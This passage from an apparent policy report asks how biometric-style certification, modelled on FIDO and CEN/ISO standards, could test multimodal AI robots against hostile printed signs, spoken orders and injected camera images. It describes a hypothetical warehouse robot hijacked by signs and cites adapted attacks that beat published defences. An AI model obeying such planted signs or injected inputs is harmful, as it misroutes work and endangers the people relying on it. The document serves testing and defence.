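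A test that used only fakes and bare fingers would not have revealed this weakness. FIDO asks vendors to list the changes that other manufacturers may make when they build the certified part into a product, and laboratories must check that these changes do no harm. By 2021, FIDO's requirements gave protective covers over a camera as an example. But the list may not include an accessory that the owner adds later.

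### Tests for digital injection

None of the tests described so far covers an attacker who bypasses the camera. The ISO/IEC testing standard, *Information technology* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes the security of the system as a whole. For remote face verification, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protection against injected and replayed images, and the laboratory checks the documentation. FIDO says later versions may add penetration testing, in which the laboratory tries to break in.

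This is a large gap for remote identity checks, where the attacker controls the phone. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026) reports that a manager at Ingenium, a test laboratory, considers presentation attack detection fairly mature and calls injection the industry's main fear in 2026. Ingenium has an interest in that view because it sells injection tests, but there is a sound technical reason for it. An attacker who shows masks to a camera has to repeat the work each time, whereas one who has found a way to inject video can run the same attack thousands of times.

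As of July 2026, the European specification CEN/TS 18099 was the only one in use for testing resistance to injection, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. CEN/TS 18099 grades attacks by the effort they need. ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires those who follow it to test for injection.

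iBeta began testing against CEN/TS 18099 in June 2026. In a sponsored article in Biometric Update, its staff describe virtual webcams as typical of Level 2 and changes to a phone's operating system as typical of Level 3. One of them recalls the upper limits as 39 points for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. A product passes if any part of the system stops the attack, even if that part was not designed to detect injection. That is reasonable, since a buyer cares whether the attack succeeds and not which component prevents it.

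ISO and IEC are developing an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, from the European text. They issued a first working draft in April 2025 and plan to publish the standard in 2027. The project brings together biometric and IT security experts. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) explains that biometric experts run large trials to calculate how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security experts check only whether an attack can succeed. A yes-or-no test suits injection because software can repeat a successful attack exactly. It suits a printed sign less well because a slightly different angle, or another run of the same model, may change the result.

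A robot can face both kinds of attack. Someone might hang a sign in front of its camera or replace the camera's images with false ones. A certificate for resistance to signs would not show whether the robot can resist replaced images, so it should state that the laboratory did not test for them.

### What a multimodal certificate would have to specify

FIDO certifies a complete recognition system, from the sensor to the decision, not just the software that compares two fingerprints. The same approach makes sense for multimodal AI. In experiments by Steinberg and Gal, changing only the system prompt greatly changed how often false warnings stopped a simulated robot, so a buyer would learn little about any particular robot from a certificate for the bare model.

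The table adapts the contents of a FIDO certificate to the hypothetical warehouse robot in the previous section.

| Item | FIDO certificate | Certificate for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name and version | Robot, camera, microphone, model version, system prompt and filters |
| Scope | Biometric trait | Printed notices, handwritten labels and spoken orders |
| Conditions | Test environment | Indoor warehouse, with the tested range of light, noise and distance |
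| Use | Sign-in or remote face verification | Moving items between shelves and bins |
| Attacker | No separate grade; every level uses the same mix of easier and harder species | Up to 12 points on the proposed effort scale |
| Result | Level and IAPAR limit | Limits for hijacks, stops and missed requests |
| Dates | Test and approval; expiry for remote face verification | Test, approval and expiry |

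The row for use has no substitute, because the robot might handle notices about bins safely and still be easy to mislead in a hospital corridor, which has different signs and different people entitled to give orders.

Keeping the model at one version is harder when it runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it without touching the robot. FIDO has a workable rule for biometric software that runs remotely. The vendor must supply the software in a self-contained package that only the laboratory controls during the test, and must not keep the test images. For a robot, this rule would also stop the developer from collecting pictures of the secret test signs. But developers of the most advanced models may refuse to hand over their software. The laboratory would then have to rely on a contract and on technical evidence that the tested version is the one in service.

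The test procedure also needs a rule for memory. Some biometric products update a user's stored reference after each successful match. FIDO has the laboratory fully train such a product and then switch off updating before the test. If a robot remembers signs it has seen, one trial could affect the next, so the laboratory should restore the same memory before every trial. It should also run a separate test in which memory carries over between trials, because an attacker could exploit what the robot has stored.

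### Why FIDO's pass marks do not fit a robot

The warehouse test has 150 trials for each refined species, the same number as FIDO's test for each fake. FIDO's 7% limit would allow ten hijacks in those trials, but it is harder to justify here because a phone can lock after five failed tries, while a sign on a wall could hijack the robot any time it passes.

Suppose the robot passes a hostile notice 50 times a day and has an independent 7% chance of obeying it each time. The chance that it obeys at least once that day is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or 97%. To keep the daily chance at 7%, the rate per pass would have to be about 0.15%. A laboratory would need about 2,100 independent trials with no hijacks to show a rate that low with 95% confidence.

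The calculation exaggerates the danger if a sign that fails once tends to keep failing, but it still shows that the pass mark has to depend on exposure. The manufacturer could also reduce the exposure, for example by having the robot ask staff to confirm any notice that changes where an item goes. The laboratory could then test the robot with that safeguard in place.

European biometric rules are stricter. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026) uses the three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). At the high level, a single successful attack within the permitted attack potential fails the product. This suits actions that could injure someone, because no number of successful attacks is acceptable there. It would probably be too strict where the harm is a misplaced parcel, because one successful attack in 1,000 trials could fail the product.

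### When an update voids the result

Under FIDO's rules, a certified device keeps its certificate after a change if the change falls within the range that the vendor documented before the test. Other changes need either a limited review, called a delta certification, or a completely new test.

| Change to a certified device | What FIDO requires |
|---|---|
| Minor hardware change with no effect on biometric performance | Limited review, including the vendor's own test data |
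| Any hardware change that affects biometric performance | New certification |
| Minor software change with no effect on matching | Limited review of the vendor's justification |
| Major software change that affects matching, same sensor | Limited retest on data from the earlier test, if the vendor has not received that data |
| Any software change together with a new sensor | New certification |

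For remote face verification, the vendor must report a significant software update or a newly found vulnerability, and FIDO decides how much testing is required. The certification scheme depends on vendors to recognise and report both.

Similar rules could work for a robot, but the line between minor and major changes would be in a different place. A few new words in a system prompt can greatly change how the robot treats signs and speech, so the laboratory should at least repeat a sample of the attacks and the genuine requests after such a change. A retrained or replaced model, a different camera, or a new ability such as opening doors should require a new test. Security patches should not be exempt. FIDO Alliance's *Certification Maintenance and Updates*, which covers complete sign-in devices, lists patches for discovered flaws among the changes that vendors must submit for review.

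Stored test data would help less than it does in biometrics. A laboratory could show old photographs of signs to an updated model and compare its answers, but it could not reproduce a robot's approach to a sign that way, because the updated robot might take a different path and see different images.

The problem is most extreme for products that learn during use. CEN's working draft *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products — Part 3* (2024) divides biometric products that use machine learning into three groups. If the software never changes, the test results remain valid for the product's whole life. If the manufacturer retrains the software in an update, a laboratory must evaluate it again as though it were new. If the product learns continuously, the laboratory must retest it at regular intervals.

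The draft sets the first interval between retests at four days unless the manufacturer chooses another. If a retest gives results at least as good as the previous ones, the interval doubles. Otherwise it halves, down to a minimum of one day. Each retest must finish within an hour, and the laboratory runs it remotely on stored samples that must include some presentation attacks. An alarm follows if performance falls from the initial result by more than half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three.

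The draft rule has two problems. Its example lets the share of genuine users rejected rise from 3% to 80% before the alarm, which contradicts the rule and is probably a misprint for 8%. More seriously, the interval between tests depends only on how well the product captures and recognises genuine users, so a product could become easier to fool while the laboratory tested it less and less often. The editors left open whether to add a measure for attacks. A version for robots would have to include the hijack rate.

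CEN completed the specification in 2026. The contents of the German edition, *Personal identification* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, show that the final version kept clauses on both retrained and continuously learning products. A companion part on face recognition took effect in July, and in August DIN began a project to turn the general part into a full European standard.

The treatment of unchanging products seems too generous, because attackers develop new fakes even though a product's error rates against the old ones may stay the same for years. FIDO's three-year limit for remote face verification handles this better. A certificate for a robot should probably expire sooner, because attackers can develop a new wording for a sign much faster than a new kind of mask.

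### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a legal duty of robustness but does not create a certificate of resistance to particular attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must, where appropriate, address threats such as inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a hostile sign. The article sets no error rate, number of trials or grade of attacker. European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and authorities will presume that a manufacturer who follows an officially recognised standard meets the requirements covered by that standard.

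The duty covers a robot only if its AI system is high-risk. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, or if it is a product or safety component that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess. The list excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, so many of the biometric products that laboratories certify fall outside Article 15.

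The duty was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it because the standards were late. The proposed final dates were December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, however, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles FIDO's list of permitted changes. The comparison fails if the planned change is retraining, because a laboratory can test the thickest and thinnest glass that a vendor allows over a fingerprint sensor but not every model that future training might produce.

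### The case for waiting

A certification programme for multimodal systems might be premature even with well-written rules. Biometric testers had known about gelatine fingers for 16 years when FIDO set its first pass marks in 2018, and those marks still allowed some fakes to succeed nearly half the time. Testers of multimodal systems have no shared collection of attacks, no agreed definition of an honest sign and few physical trials to draw on.

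The defences are less mature too. Nasr and colleagues devised adapted attacks that got past most of the published defences for text models that they tried. A programme that allowed such attacks might certify nothing, but one that excluded them could certify a robot that a determined attacker would defeat within days. Warehouse managers who trusted the certificate might then remove human checks.

Slow testing is another difficulty. iBeta estimates that a FIDO device test takes two to three months. If a manufacturer replaces its model every three months, the certificate for each version will arrive at about the same time as the next version. Manufacturers might delay security fixes to keep a certificate, which would leave users worse off.

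The best argument against waiting is that FIDO tightened its weak first pass marks within two years, and by then laboratories had experience of making fakes and running the test. Buyers are also choosing robots now, with little besides manufacturers' claims to guide them, and a long wait for a perfect test would not help them.

Testing could start without a pass mark, following ISO's approach. Laboratories could test robots by a common method and publish the error rates, the attacker's grade and the exact configuration. Buyers could then compare products and decide what risk to accept. Certification could follow for narrow uses, such as robots in closed warehouses, once two laboratories that made their own signs from the same briefs got similar results on the same robot. If their results differed widely, a pass would depend more on the choice of laboratory than on the robot.
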